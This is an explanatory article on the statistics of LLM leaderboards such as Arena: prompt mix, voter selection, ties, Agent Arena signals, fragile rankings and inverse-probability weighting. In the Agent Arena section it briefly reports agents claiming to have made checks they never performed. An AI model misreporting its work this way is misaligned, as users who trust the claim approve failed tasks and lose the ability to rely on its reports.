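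In *What’s up with Llama 3?* (2024), LMSYS found that the win rate of Meta's Llama 3 dropped faster than those of other leading models as prompts met more of the criteria for difficulty. In a sample of 3,500 battles, about 27% counted as hard. If that share had been higher, Llama 3 would have had a lower score with the same answers.

Arena Expert, which opened in November 2025, includes only the hardest prompts from expert users, according to Arena's *Studying the Frontier*. That analysis compared the general and expert scores of 139 models, using data from December 1, 2025 and adjusting statistically for the style of the answers.

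| | General score | Expert score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1460 | 1545 | +85 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1465 | 1440 | −25 |

On general prompts the two models were almost level, with Opus 4.5 expected to win 49% of decisive votes. On expert prompts Opus 4.5 led by 105 points, which gives it an expected 65%. This 110-point change in the gap between the models doesn't depend on how Arena aligns the general and expert scales, although the change in each model's own score does.

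Arena also compared thinking models, which write out their reasoning before answering, with models that don't. The median thinking model gained 15 points on expert prompts, while the median non-thinking model lost 9. But Opus 4.5 gained more without thinking (85 points) than with it (about 52), and o1-preview, an early OpenAI thinking model, lost 11.

Arena attributes the wider gaps to experts' higher standards. That is plausible, but the expert leaderboard changes both the prompts and the voters, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Experts might judge responses to ordinary prompts much as other people do, but send prompts on which the models differ more. To tell these explanations apart, Arena would need experts' votes on ordinary prompts or other users' votes on expert prompts.

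A large lead on this leaderboard also doesn't mean experts are happy with the answers. AI Engineer's *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (2026), based on a talk by Peter Gostev that used Arena's data, lists satisfying expert users among the things models still do badly.

### A ranking for each kind of prompt

Arena publishes separate leaderboards for categories such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. The simplest way to make one is to refit the Bradley–Terry model using only the votes on that kind of prompt. The resulting ranking is more specific but less precise, because it uses fewer votes. If 7% of a model's 10,000 votes are on mathematics, its margin of error is about 7 points on the overall leaderboard and about 26 on the mathematics leaderboard.

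Such margins can make a leaderboard nearly useless for choosing between the top models. Sargent and colleagues looked at Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026 and found that the first-place model had a rank spread of 1 to 29. The top five models had an average of 27 possible ranks each. The votes don't establish an order among these models, though the models may still differ in mathematical ability.

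Prompt-to-Leaderboard, which the arena's researchers introduced in 2025, trains a language model on all the prompts and votes together instead of dividing the votes into groups. The model takes a prompt and returns a Bradley–Terry score for every chatbot on that prompt. A vote on one algebra question can then inform the ranking for another, even one that nobody has sent before. Someone can also run the method on their own prompts to get a personal leaderboard. The scores for a single prompt are predictions, and they are hard to check because most prompts get only one vote. Researchers can test the method only by how well it predicts votes over many prompts.

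One practical test is routing, which sends each prompt to the model with the best predicted score. In January 2025, a router built with this method took first place on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. In the example of A and B, the two models tie when 20% of prompts are about coding, but a router that sends coding prompts to A and everything else to B would beat either of them 54% of the time, a lead of about 28 points. Routing helps only if the best model varies between prompts in a way the router can predict, so the first-place finish is good evidence that one overall score leaves out useful information. In February 2026, Arena released its own router, Max, which draws on more than 5 million votes.

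Prompt-to-Leaderboard predicts scores, but a user may also want to know how certain a rank is for a particular kind of prompt. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, used a simpler model that makes this possible. Each chatbot $i$ has a basic score plus an adjustment for each feature of the prompt:

$$\xi_i(x) = \beta_{0i} + x^{\top}\beta_i$$

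If the features are labels such as "code" or "creativity", $x$ is a row of ones and zeros showing which labels apply, and $\beta_i$ holds the chatbot's adjustment for each label. The method then computes a confidence interval for the difference between each pair of chatbots on prompts with those labels. It counts the rivals clearly ahead of each chatbot and those clearly behind it to get a range of possible ranks, much like Arena's rank spread.

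Estimating the difference between two models' scores is a more sensitive test than checking whether their intervals overlap. Suppose two models are 16 points apart and each score has a margin of 10 points. Their intervals overlap, but if the errors are independent, the margin for the difference is only about 14 points, so a single comparison would show a real lead. Avelar Menendez and colleagues widen the intervals to account for many comparisons at once.

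They applied the method to ten models in LMArena's release of about 140,000 battles. Two of the models ranked very differently depending on the kind of prompt. The table gives each one's estimated rank, followed by its possible ranks in brackets.

| | Code label only | Specificity label only | Complex coding | Creative tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 5 (3–8) | 1 (1) | 10 (10) | 1 (1) |
| Qwen-Max | 1 (1–4) | 10 (6–10) | 2 (1–3) | 9 (4–10) |

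The last two columns combine several labels. Grok-4's last place on complex coding comes from adding up its adjustments for six labels, including code, problem-solving and technical accuracy. The statistical model treats these effects as additive, and the narrow range of ranks doesn't account for error in that assumption. For single labels, most chatbots' ranges covered more than half of the ten places, so the data support a few strong contrasts better than ten complete rankings.

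Prompt length gave a similar result. Avelar Menendez and colleagues compared five older models using about 55,000 battles. For prompts of 14 to 88 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), GPT-4-1106 was clearly first, GPT-4-0613 second and Vicuna-7b last. Beyond 1,127 tokens, each of the five could have held any rank. The method fits a straight line to each model's score as prompts get longer, and the slopes were too uncertain to rank the models on very long prompts, so the votes would have been almost no help to a developer choosing a model for long documents.

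### Is real use the right target?

One argument for using the arena's own mix of prompts is that every evaluation has a mix, and an arena's at least comes from what people ask. Compiling AlpacaEval's 805 questions also meant deciding how much each subject would count, and nobody had special authority to decide that. For a company that must choose one model for a general chatbot, with users much like Arena's, the average is close to what it needs, because $\theta_{AB}$ is the share of requests on which users would prefer A.

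People who visit an arena differ from the public, and this affects the prompts they write. Chiang and colleagues expected their users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, and warned that prompts from a chat website might not resemble those from businesses or specialized fields. Singh and colleagues also describe a user base that leans towards developers. They cite a sample of 33,000 conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer, and note that the site rejected prompts longer than 12,000 characters. The ranking therefore excluded work such as reading long contracts.

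The average also counts votes rather than people. In LMArena's mid-2025 data, about 30% of votes came after an earlier vote in the same session, and the longest session contained 118 votes. If each vote has the same weight, the user in that session counts 118 times as much as someone who voted once.

In September 2025 the data-labelling company Scale AI launched SEAL Showdown, a competing leaderboard that tries to reach other users and ranks models separately by region, profession and age. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reports that its voters come from more than 100 countries and get free access to the models instead of pay. Scale Labs, the company's research group, studied 583,043 prompts from its chat application and took users' professions from their CVs. It rated 51% of legal professionals' prompts about law as highly difficult, and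 61% of medical professionals' prompts about medicine. These users are not a random sample of lawyers and doctors either, since they all work with Scale. Still, their prompts suggest that a ranking based on a general mix of prompts, with few professional questions, would be a poor guide for a law firm or a hospital.

Someone who knows their own mix of requests can reweight the results. If 60% of a team's requests are about coding, A's average in the earlier example becomes 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.60, which corresponds to a lead of 70 points. The calculation assumes that the team's coding requests resemble those in the arena and that its members would vote as the arena's users do. Either assumption could fail for a team that maintains old banking software.

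The choice of target also determines what counts as progress. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small language model that differed only in how much of their training data came from the arena. They tested each version on 500 difficult arena prompts, using GPT-4o to compare its answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

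| Arena data in training | Win rate on arena prompts | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The researchers interpret this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model had adapted to the test without becoming better in general. That is a fair description for someone who wants a model with broad knowledge, but the higher win rate could be a real improvement for someone whose users send prompts like the arena's, provided those users agree with GPT-4o's judgments.

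Even a perfectly representative sample of requests would not be enough to decide which model to deploy, because how often people ask for something is a poor guide to how much the answer matters. Suppose 99% of a clinic's requests are for help with routine letters and 1% are questions about drug doses. A model that wins 55% of the comparisons on letters and only 10% of those on doses still wins 54.55% overall, a lead of about 32 Elo points. The clinic would be wise to choose the other model anyway, because the answers about doses matter much more.

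## Which conversations produce a usable judgment?

A prompt affects the ranking only if its writer votes and Arena keeps the vote. Many users leave without voting, and Arena filters out some of the votes cast. The ranking is meant to reflect an average over prompts, and this selection changes which prompts and preferences go into that average.

### Who votes

Published figures give only rough limits on how often people vote. In the totals for June 2026, there was at most about one vote for every eight conversations. In the site's first year, Chiang and colleagues counted about 90,000 voters by January 2024 and over a million visitors by March. Both comparisons include people who used direct chat, where there was usually nothing to vote on, so neither gives the share of battles that end in a vote.

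If the people who vote are a random sample of users, a low voting rate only widens the error margins. The ranking becomes biased when the decision to vote depends on which answer the user liked. Suppose users prefer models A and B equally often, but people who like A's short answers tend to copy them and close the page without voting, while people who like B's chattier answers tend to stay and vote. B then wins more of the recorded votes.

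| | Users who prefer A | Users who prefer B |
|---|---|---|
| Battles | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Share who vote | 10% | 15% |
| Votes | 500 | 750 |

B gets 60% of the votes and a lead of 70 points over an equally good model. If A's true lead were 40 points, B would still come out 30 points ahead, and the ranking would put the two in the wrong order. In general, if $v_A$ is the share of users preferring A who vote, and $v_B$ the same for B, then

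$$\text{recorded odds for A} = \text{true odds for A} \times \frac{v_A}{v_B}$$

Collecting more votes narrows the error margin but doesn't correct the score, and the error may be impossible to detect from the votes. If users who prefer model $i$ vote at a rate $v_i$ that doesn't depend on its opponent, the recorded results still fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, with each model's score shifted by $400 \log_{10} v_i$.

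How often users vote can also depend on the prompt. In the earlier example, A was better at coding, and the models tied when 20% of prompts were about coding. If users vote twice as often on coding prompts, a third of the votes will come from those prompts, and A will lead by 23 points.

This second bias is easier to correct. Arena has the prompts from battles without a vote, so it could compare them with the prompts from battles with one and reweight the votes. But it doesn't know which answer a user who didn't vote preferred. To find out, it would have to get verdicts from a random sample of the people who normally leave without voting.

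### Ties and "both are bad"

Some votes don't pick a winner, and a ranking needs a rule for how to count them. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports that they made up more than a third of votes in 1.8 million battles from May 2023 to August 2024, with 18.7% ties and 17.0% "both are bad".

LMSYS gave each model half a win, and the alternative is to drop the ties.

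Suppose A wins 48 of 100 battles, B wins 16, and 36 have no winner. If each battle without a winner counts as half a win for both models, A scores 66% and leads by 115 rating points. If those battles are dropped, A wins 75% of the rest and leads by 191. The rule therefore greatly affects the gaps between models but seems to have little effect on their order. When Chen and colleagues calculated ratings both ways, the two sets had a correlation of 0.999.

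The half-win rule also treats "both are bad" like any other tie, so a user who finds both answers useless affects the scores in the same way as one who finds them equally excellent.

When a battle takes place in a direct chat, the user can skip the vote. Arena discards skipped battles, so every vote it keeps from direct chats names a winner. A user who finds two answers equally good therefore adds a tie to the data in a standard battle, but may add nothing in a direct chat.

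### Voters have become harder to please

"Both are bad" is an absolute judgment, because the user compares the answers with some idea of what is acceptable. Chen and colleagues studied whether that standard changes over time. From LMSYS's public record of votes, they kept only battles between models that had not changed, which were dated versions that companies promise not to alter and open models with published weights. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models.

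They then compared each pair with itself at different times. For vote $i$ on pair $p$ in month $t$, they fitted

$$\text{BothBad}_{ipt} = \alpha_p + \beta \cdot \text{months}_t + \gamma^{\top} x_i + \varepsilon_{ipt}$$

The left side is 1 if the user voted "both are bad" and 0 otherwise. The term $\alpha_p$ gives each pair of models its own baseline, so the arrival of better models can't affect the result. The optional $x_i$ describes the prompt, $\varepsilon_{ipt}$ is random error, and $\beta$ is the monthly change in the probability of a "both are bad" vote for the same two models.

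The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18. In a simpler comparison of the 14 pairs that voters judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share rose for every pair, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average.

Prompts may have become harder, companies may have changed how they ran the models, and the website's design changed several times. The researchers checked these explanations by repeating the analysis on different parts of the data or with extra controls.

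| Comparison | Rise per month, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All votes on unchanged pairs | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for prompt content and conversation length | 1.57 |
| Easy English prompts with a single turn | 1.30 |
| Models whose answers stayed the same length | 1.16 |
| Only within periods between website changes | 1.03 |
| Same voter over time | 1.90 |
| Same voter on the same pair | 2.30 |
| Newcomers' first votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

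A change in who votes can't explain the rise within individual voters, though a "voter" here is a network address that several people may share. Newcomers were also harsher from their first recorded vote, which suggests they had become used to better AI elsewhere. Seeing a strong model in the previous battle did not make the next verdict harsher.

The main weakness of this explanation is again that the data include only people who voted. If satisfied users gradually stopped voting, the share of "both are bad" votes would rise even if nobody's standards had changed. The same could happen if individual voters became less likely to vote when they were satisfied. The data also lack prompt text, so the controls rely on labels such as "complexity" and could miss some of the increase in difficulty. Rising standards are still the most likely explanation, since the share rises even for easy prompts,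 but the size of the effect is less certain than the standard error suggests.

Across all battles, including those with new models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose only from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024. Yet the models improved so much over that period that an average model from the last month would be expected to score 78% against an average model from the first. The raw share therefore reflects almost none of their progress.

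Relative judgments were much steadier. Over seven months in 2024, the stronger model in a pair won 66.5% of decisive votes, with an estimated trend of 0.00 points a month. The 95% interval allows for a total change of at most 1.9 points in either direction. In the same seven months, "both are bad" votes became more common by about 14 points. The evidence for 2023 is less consistent, because the stronger model's share fell by up to 9.4 points in the first months, when there were few votes and few models.

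However, scores can change even when the order of the models stays the same. Suppose the stronger model always wins 66.5% of decisive votes and 19% of votes are ordinary ties. If "both are bad" rises from 10% to 24% of votes and counts as half a win for each side, the stronger model's lead shrinks from 83 points to 66, and the models appear to be converging even though only the voters have changed.

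Unchanged models can be used to correct this. Chen and colleagues took 18 models with many votes and estimated each one's monthly drift using only pairs that did not include that model. Subtracting that drift cut the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. They also suggest asking voters in every battle which answer is better and whether each is acceptable.

### Agent Arena: signals instead of votes

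In June 2026 Arena launched Agent Arena, a leaderboard that does not need votes between two answers. It ranks models on how well they work as agents, using tools to carry out longer tasks such as building a website or analyzing a set of files. The user works with one agent throughout, sometimes over hundreds of turns.

The platform chooses a model at random for each session and does not reveal its name, even after the user gives feedback. It then looks for signals of success or failure in the session. Arena started with five:

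- Confirmed Success: whether the user's last click on a task was "approve" or "disapprove".
- Praise vs. Complaint: whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaints.
- Steerability: whether the agent fixed a mistake after the user corrected it.
- Bash Recovery: how many further commands the agent needed after an error in Bash, a program for running text commands on a computer.
- Tool Hallucination: whether the agent tried to use a tool that does not exist.

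For each signal, Arena estimates how much better a model does than the average model. With $M$ models and a session outcome $Y$, this is

$$\tau_m = E[Y \mid m] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m'=1}^{M} E[Y \mid m']$$

Because Arena assigns models at random, no model gets easier tasks or friendlier users on average. The difference in outcomes therefore estimates the model's causal effect, as in a clinical trial. The headline score averages the signals. By November 2026 the main index used four signals, leaving out Tool Hallucination and renaming Confirmed Success to Task Completion. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which uses the same four, covered 69 models and 1,064,228 sessions.

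Random assignment makes the sessions comparable at the start, but a signal may appear in only some of them. In one week before the launch, 41.1% of 128,244 sessions ran a Bash command, so the Bash signal could cover at most that share. The agent chooses which tools to use, so it partly determines which sessions run Bash.

Arena has since corrected two signals that had this problem. Until October 12, 2026, Bash Recovery measured only how quickly an agent recovered from a failure, so sessions without a failure did not count. Here is an invented example:

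| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Bash commands | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Failures | 20 | 500 |
| Average number of commands needed to recover | 3 | 1.5 |
| Failures per command | 0.2% | 5% |

The old score would favour agent B, which makes 25 times as many mistakes as agent A. B's mistakes are mostly typing errors that it can fix at once, while A fails only on difficult problems. The new signal, Bash Reliability, measures failures per command and ranks A first. Arena also replaced the fixed rules for detecting failures with an LLM judge, because the rules had counted some searches that ran correctly but found nothing as errors.

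Steerability had the same flaw until September 30. It covered only turns in which the user had corrected the agent. Suppose users correct agent A in 50 of 1,000 turns and agent B in 200. A fixes 30 of its mistakes (60%) and B fixes 150 (75%). B would have had the better score, although it left 50 mistakes unfixed and A left only 20. The new version evaluates every turn that Arena can judge, so an agent also gets credit for being right the first time. Arena noted that the newest frontier models need fewer corrections, an advantage the old score missed.

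In both cases, Arena assigned the models fairly but then compared them on sessions whose inclusion depended on the models' own mistakes, a bias that a larger sample would not have corrected.

Task Completion still involves some selection because it depends on users clicking a button, much as a battle depends on a vote. The platform may also switch to another model when a response is likely to fail, and leaving out those sessions would hide some of a model's worst failures. Users can also be wrong about whether a task succeeded. In October 2026 Arena introduced a separate Alignment Index, comparing 27 models across 90,000 sessions, and found agents claiming to have made checks they never performed. A user who believes such a claim may well click "approve".

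### How few votes can decide first place

If the top models are close, discarding even a few votes can change which one ranks first. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Trying every set would take far too long, so they estimated each vote's effect on the gap between two models, removed the votes with the largest effects and refitted the Bradley–Terry model to check the result. The method can miss a smaller set, but any change of leader it reports is real.

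| Data | Judge | Votes removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | LLM | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Search Arena | Users | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | LLM | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

On Chatbot Arena, the top two models were both preview versions of GPT-4. In the two decisive votes, one of them lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have a large effect because a vote's effect grows with the gap between the result and the prediction. That gap is 0.5 for a loss to an equal opponent and 0.95 for a loss to an opponent that the model should beat 95% of the time.

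This is a worst case. When Huang and colleagues removed 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes at random, about 575 votes, the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. The result mainly shows that the top two models were practically tied, which a rank spread would also show. But using confidence intervals doesn't remove the sensitivity completely, because removing 29 selected votes changed which models shared first place.

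MT-bench was far more robust. Its designers wrote 80 questions to separate strong models from weak ones, and experts judged the answers. Huang and colleagues think these choices probably explain the difference. The expert judges are probably not the main reason, since MT-bench remained fairly robust and Chatbot Arena remained fragile when an LLM did the judging. The questions may matter more, but the comparison can't isolate their effect, because MT-bench also compared only six models, and a larger gap between the top two would make any ranking harder to overturn.

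Deleting votes just because they are surprising would be a mistake, since a weak model sometimes gives the better answer and removing those votes would favour the models already at the top. Careless votes can distort rankings even when nobody has picked them for their effect. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhao, Rush and Goyal in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five ranks.

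### Anonymity and deliberate manipulation

Anonymity depends partly on users not writing prompts that expose a model's identity. The keyword filter discards votes from conversations that name a model or its maker, so it can also discard an honest vote on a question about the history of OpenAI. Chiang and colleagues also used a moderation tool, which flagged 3% of requests as unsafe.

Someone who can recognize the models could vote for a favourite every time. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), Yangsibo Huang, Milad Nasr and colleagues identified the model behind an answer with more than 95% accuracy. In an offline simulation without defences such as bot protection, they could alter the leaderboard with about a thousand votes. They worked with Chatbot Arena's developers on safeguards and proposed measures including requiring users to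 log in, limiting how often they can vote and detecting malicious votes.

Chiang and colleagues had already tried a statistical test for suspicious users. It compares each vote with earlier votes on the same pair of models and calculates a p-value, which is small if the vote is unusual. It then combines a user's p-values into one number:

$$M_j = -2\sum_{i=1}^{j} \log p_i$$

A high value after $j$ votes means the user's votes, taken together, are unlikely to occur by chance. The test checks this value at five random points within the first 100 votes, so that a manipulator can't plan around the checks. The researchers tried it on 25 users with meaningless or repetitive prompts and 25 normal users. At the stricter of two settings, it flagged 14 users, 13 of them correctly. It missed the other 12 suspicious users, who behaved normally some of the time.

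Arena publishes some of its votes, with the prompts and model names, so outsiders can look for suspicious patterns. But the records include only votes, so outsiders can't tell how many people read two answers and left without voting.

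## Does it matter which pairs of models are shown?

A platform's pair-selection policy sets the probability that each pair of models appears in the next standard battle. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the votes exactly, the policy affects only the precision of the scores. Otherwise, changing the policy can change the order of the models, even with unlimited votes.

### What the fit does with frequent pairs

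Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the probability that the platform shows A and B, and $\theta_{AB}$ the average chance that A wins. With very many votes, an ordinary unweighted fit settles on the strengths that satisfy, for every model A,

$$\sum_{B \neq A} \pi_{AB}\left[\theta_{AB} - \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B)}}\right] = 0$$

The term in brackets is the gap between A's true win rate against B and the rate the scores predict. If the Bradley–Terry model is true, one set of scores makes every gap zero, and those scores solve the equation whatever $\pi$ is. If it is false, some gaps remain, and the fit can only make each chatbot's positive and negative gaps cancel out. Gaps on frequent pairs get more weight, so the fit predicts those pairs well and rare pairs less well.

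Suppose three models are equally strong, the Bradley–Terry model is true, and users cast 10,000 decisive votes. If the platform shows all three pairs equally often, the 95% interval for the difference between any two models' scores extends about 10 points either way. If A against B makes up 80% of the battles and the other two pairs 10% each, the interval for A against B narrows to about 7 points either way, while the intervals for C against A and C against B widen to about 16. The scores converge to the same values in both cases as votes accumulate.

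### Why one score per model can fail

Models' relative strengths vary by prompt. In the earlier example with easy and hard prompts, A beat C less often than the formula predicted, so A's fitted lead over C depends on how often the platform shows that pair. The lead is about 230 points if all pairs are shown equally often, but it approaches 302 if A and C hardly ever meet and approaches 186 if almost every battle is between them.

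Users also want different things. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 60% of users rank six models, A to F, in alphabetical order and 40% rank them in reverse. The earlier letter therefore wins 60% of the time in every pair. Suppose almost all battles are A–B, A–F or C–F. A win rate of 60% corresponds to 70 points, so the fit puts B and F 70 points below A, and C 70 points above F. C is then level with A and 70 points ahead of B, although 60% of users prefer B to C.

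Showing all pairs equally often would restore the alphabetical order, but it would not solve the problem Haghtalab and colleagues study. They describe a second population with the same win rates, in which every user's favourite is one of the top three models, A, B or C. In the first population, 40% of users like those three models least. Because the win rates are the same, no weighting of the pairs can distinguish the two populations.

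A model's chances of winning can also depend on the conversation. In battles within direct chats, Arena found that the model on the left had an advantage, as did a model from the same company as the one that wrote the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each effect to the Bradley–Terry fit to keep both effects out of the models' scores.

In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) fitted 30 versions of the Bradley–Terry model and its relatives to 1,374,996 votes on 129 chatbots. For the top 25 chatbots, the standard formula's predictions differed noticeably from the observed win rates, while a version that treated ties more flexibly matched them closely. The order at the top hardly changed between versions, though weaker chatbots moved more.

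That is reassuring about the top of the leaderboard, but it doesn't settle whether pair frequencies matter. All 30 versions used the same votes, which were spread unevenly across pairs. They also all give the higher-scoring model the better chance of winning any pairing, so none of them could represent a cycle.

### A cycle of three models

In a cycle, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Each of the three could win 60% of the time if the models had different specialities:

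| Kind of prompt | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | A | B | C |
| Writing | B | C | A |
| Mathematics | C | A | B |

Suppose the three kinds of prompt are equally common, and on each kind a model beats the one ranked just below it at odds of 8.3 to 1. The Bradley–Terry model then holds exactly within each kind. A beats B on 89% of coding and mathematics prompts but only about 1% of writing prompts, so it wins 60% of the time overall. By the same calculation, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time.

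The example is deliberately extreme, because no order of these models is better than any other. If the platform shows all pairs equally often, each model wins half its battles and all three tie. If it shows one pair eight times as often as each of the others, a ranking appears:

| Most frequent pair | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A–B | +29 | −29 | 0 |
| B–C | 0 | +29 | −29 |
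| C–A | −29 | 0 | +29 |

For the second row, C's equation puts its strength exactly halfway between the other two. If $d$ is A's lead over C, then A's lead over B is $2d$, and A's own equation becomes

$$8\left[0.6 - \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2d}}\right] + \left[0.4 - \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}\right] = 0$$

The solution is $d \approx 0.166$, or 29 points. These scores predict that A beats B 58% of the time, close to the true 60%, and that A beats C 54% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. With 10,000 votes, the margin of error on A's lead over C would be about 16 points, so the leaderboard would show A clearly ahead of C, even though C usually beats A. More votes would narrow the margin of error, but the lead would stay around 29 points.

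### Giving rare pairs more weight

Inverse-probability weighting removes this effect by dividing each vote by the probability that the platform would show that pair. Sargent and colleagues start with the ranking they want, which gives every pair equal weight, and look for an equation that produces it from unevenly collected votes.

For model A, let $g_t$ be the result of battle $t$ (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) minus the predicted chance of a win, or zero if A did not take part. If $\pi_t$ is the probability of the pair that the platform showed in battle $t$, the weighted fit solves

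$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{g_t}{\pi_t} = 0$$

for every model at once, where $T$ is the number of battles. To see why this works, consider what the next battle adds on average. A meets B with probability $\pi_{AB}$, and the weight is then $1/\pi_{AB}$, so the two cancel:

$$\sum_{B \neq A}\pi_{AB}\cdot\frac{1}{\pi_{AB}}\left[\theta_{AB} - \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B)}}\right] = \sum_{B \neq A}\left[\theta_{AB} - \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B)}}\right]$$

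Setting the right-hand side to zero gives the equation for the target scores, in which every pair counts equally and the pair-selection policy no longer appears.

In the cycle, suppose A–B has a probability of 0.8 and each of the other pairs 0.1. Out of 10,000 battles, the expected results are:

| Pair | Battles | Weight | Wins after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 8,000 | 1.25 | A 6,000, B 4,000 |
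| B–C | 1,000 | 10 | B 6,000, C 4,000 |
| C–A | 1,000 | 10 | C 6,000, A 4,000 |

Every model now has 10,000 weighted wins and 10,000 weighted losses, so the three tie again. The formula still predicts 50% for each pair, when the true figure is 60%. Weighting keeps the scores from depending on which pairs the platform shows most often, but it doesn't make the Bradley–Terry model true.

Chiang and colleagues weight all pairs equally by default, but someone who cares only about the leading models might give more weight to the pairs among them. The same method works for any such target if the weight for each pair is its desired share divided by the probability that it was shown.

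### What the weights require

The platform has to know the probability of showing each pair at the time of each battle. Counting the votes afterwards isn't always a good substitute. Suppose a platform runs 10,000 battles in May and 10,000 in June, and shows A against B in 40% of them in May and 10% in June. Because the prompts change, A wins 70% of these battles in May and 50% in June. Over both months, A wins 3,300 of 5,000 votes, or 66%. Weighting the May votes by 2.5 and the June votes by 10 gives 60%, the average of the two months. A weight based on the total number of A–B votes would be the same for both months, so the figure would stay at 66%.

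The same applies within a single month if the policy depends on the prompt, for example by sending more coding questions to certain models. The probability used must then be the one for that prompt.

Every pair must have a probability of being shown that is well above zero. A pair with a probability of 0.001 appears about ten times in 10,000 battles, and each vote gets a weight of 1,000, which is one divided by that probability. Those ten votes together count as much as the thousand votes on a pair shown in 10% of battles. Sargent and colleagues proved that if a pair's probability keeps falling towards zero, no well-behaved method can estimate its win rate with an error that shrinks at the usual rate, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of battles. This limit holds even with a highly accurate LLM judge, as long as human votes remain partly unpredictable.

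Even moderate weights reduce precision somewhat. In the earlier example of three equal models, where A–B took up 80% of the battles, weighting increases the margin of error for A against B from 7 points to 11. If the Bradley–Terry model were true, this loss of precision would bring no benefit. Since real votes don't fit the model exactly, weighting is usually worth the loss, and a platform can limit the loss by keeping the probabilities from becoming too unequal.

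Finally, the platform must draw the pair without knowing how the user will vote. It may use all earlier votes and the prompt, but it must not generate both answers and then substitute another pair because the answers seem too similar to produce a clear winner. Doing so would remove battles that were likely to end in ties, and weights based on the original probabilities could not recover those missing votes.

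The theory also assumes that the selection probabilities settle over time, that battles draw on a fixed population of prompts and voters, and that no model always beats another.

### A test with ten models

Checking the method requires knowing the correct result, which an arena can't provide. Sargent and colleagues therefore simulated an arena with a dataset of ten models' answers to each of about 64,000 prompts. A reward model, a program that scores answers, replaced the voters. The answer with the higher score won, unless the scores were close enough to count as a tie, as they were in about 27.5% of comparisons. Because the dataset had all ten models' answers to every prompt, the researchers could fit the Bradley–Terry model to all possible comparisons and treat the result as the truth.

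The researchers simulated arenas of 10,000 battles each, choosing a pair completely at random 10% of the time and otherwise following one of four policies. They then computed 90% confidence intervals for the score differences in all 45 pairs of models, and repeated the process 1,000 times. A pair's coverage is the share of runs in which its interval contained the true difference, and it should be about 0.90. The table gives the coverage for the worst of the 45 pairs.

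| Policy | Pairs it favours | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Those among the current top five | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Uncertainty-based | Those with nearly equal scores | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Arena's 2024 rule | Those whose estimates would gain most from another vote | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Variant of Arena's 2025 policy | Those that include models in the top 30% | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Under the greedy policy, a pair from the top five appeared more than 40 times as often as any other pair. Without weights in the analysis, the interval for at least one pair did not contain the true difference in 60% of runs. The 2024 rule did well without weights because it spreads battles almost evenly. The 2025 variant triples a model's sampling weight if it is in the top 30%, so two leading models meet about seven times as often as two weaker ones.

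The weighted results are slightly below 0.90, but that is close to what chance would produce. With 1,000 runs, each coverage figure has a standard error of about 0.01, and the lowest of 45 such figures would typically be about 0.88 even if every interval were correct.

Coverage counts a miss of a fraction of a point the same as a large one. The same small bias also lowers coverage further as votes accumulate, because the interval narrows around the wrong value. An unweighted leaderboard with millions of votes could therefore have worse coverage than these simulations even if its scores were off by only a few points. The simulations also had ideal conditions for weighting, with exact selection probabilities, an unchanging set of prompts and a vote in every battle.

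### Arena-Rank and the claim of unbiased scores

Arena has weighted its votes in some form for years. Chiang and colleagues used inverse-probability weighting in 2024, and the Arena-Rank package includes reweighting, which LMArena introduced to treat models with fewer battles fairly.

The package's introductory example loads only the names of the two models and the winner of each battle. Without selection probabilities, any weights would have to come from the number of votes on each pair. Such weights have the advantage of also correcting for any tendency of users to vote less often on less interesting pairs, but they can't correct for a pair whose battles were concentrated in one month or on one kind of prompt.

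Reweighting also can't replace missing votes. In the sample output on LMArena's package page, the interval extends about 6 points either side of the score for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 points for one of its earlier preview versions. The preview version's variance is six times as large, about what one would expect with a sixth of the votes.

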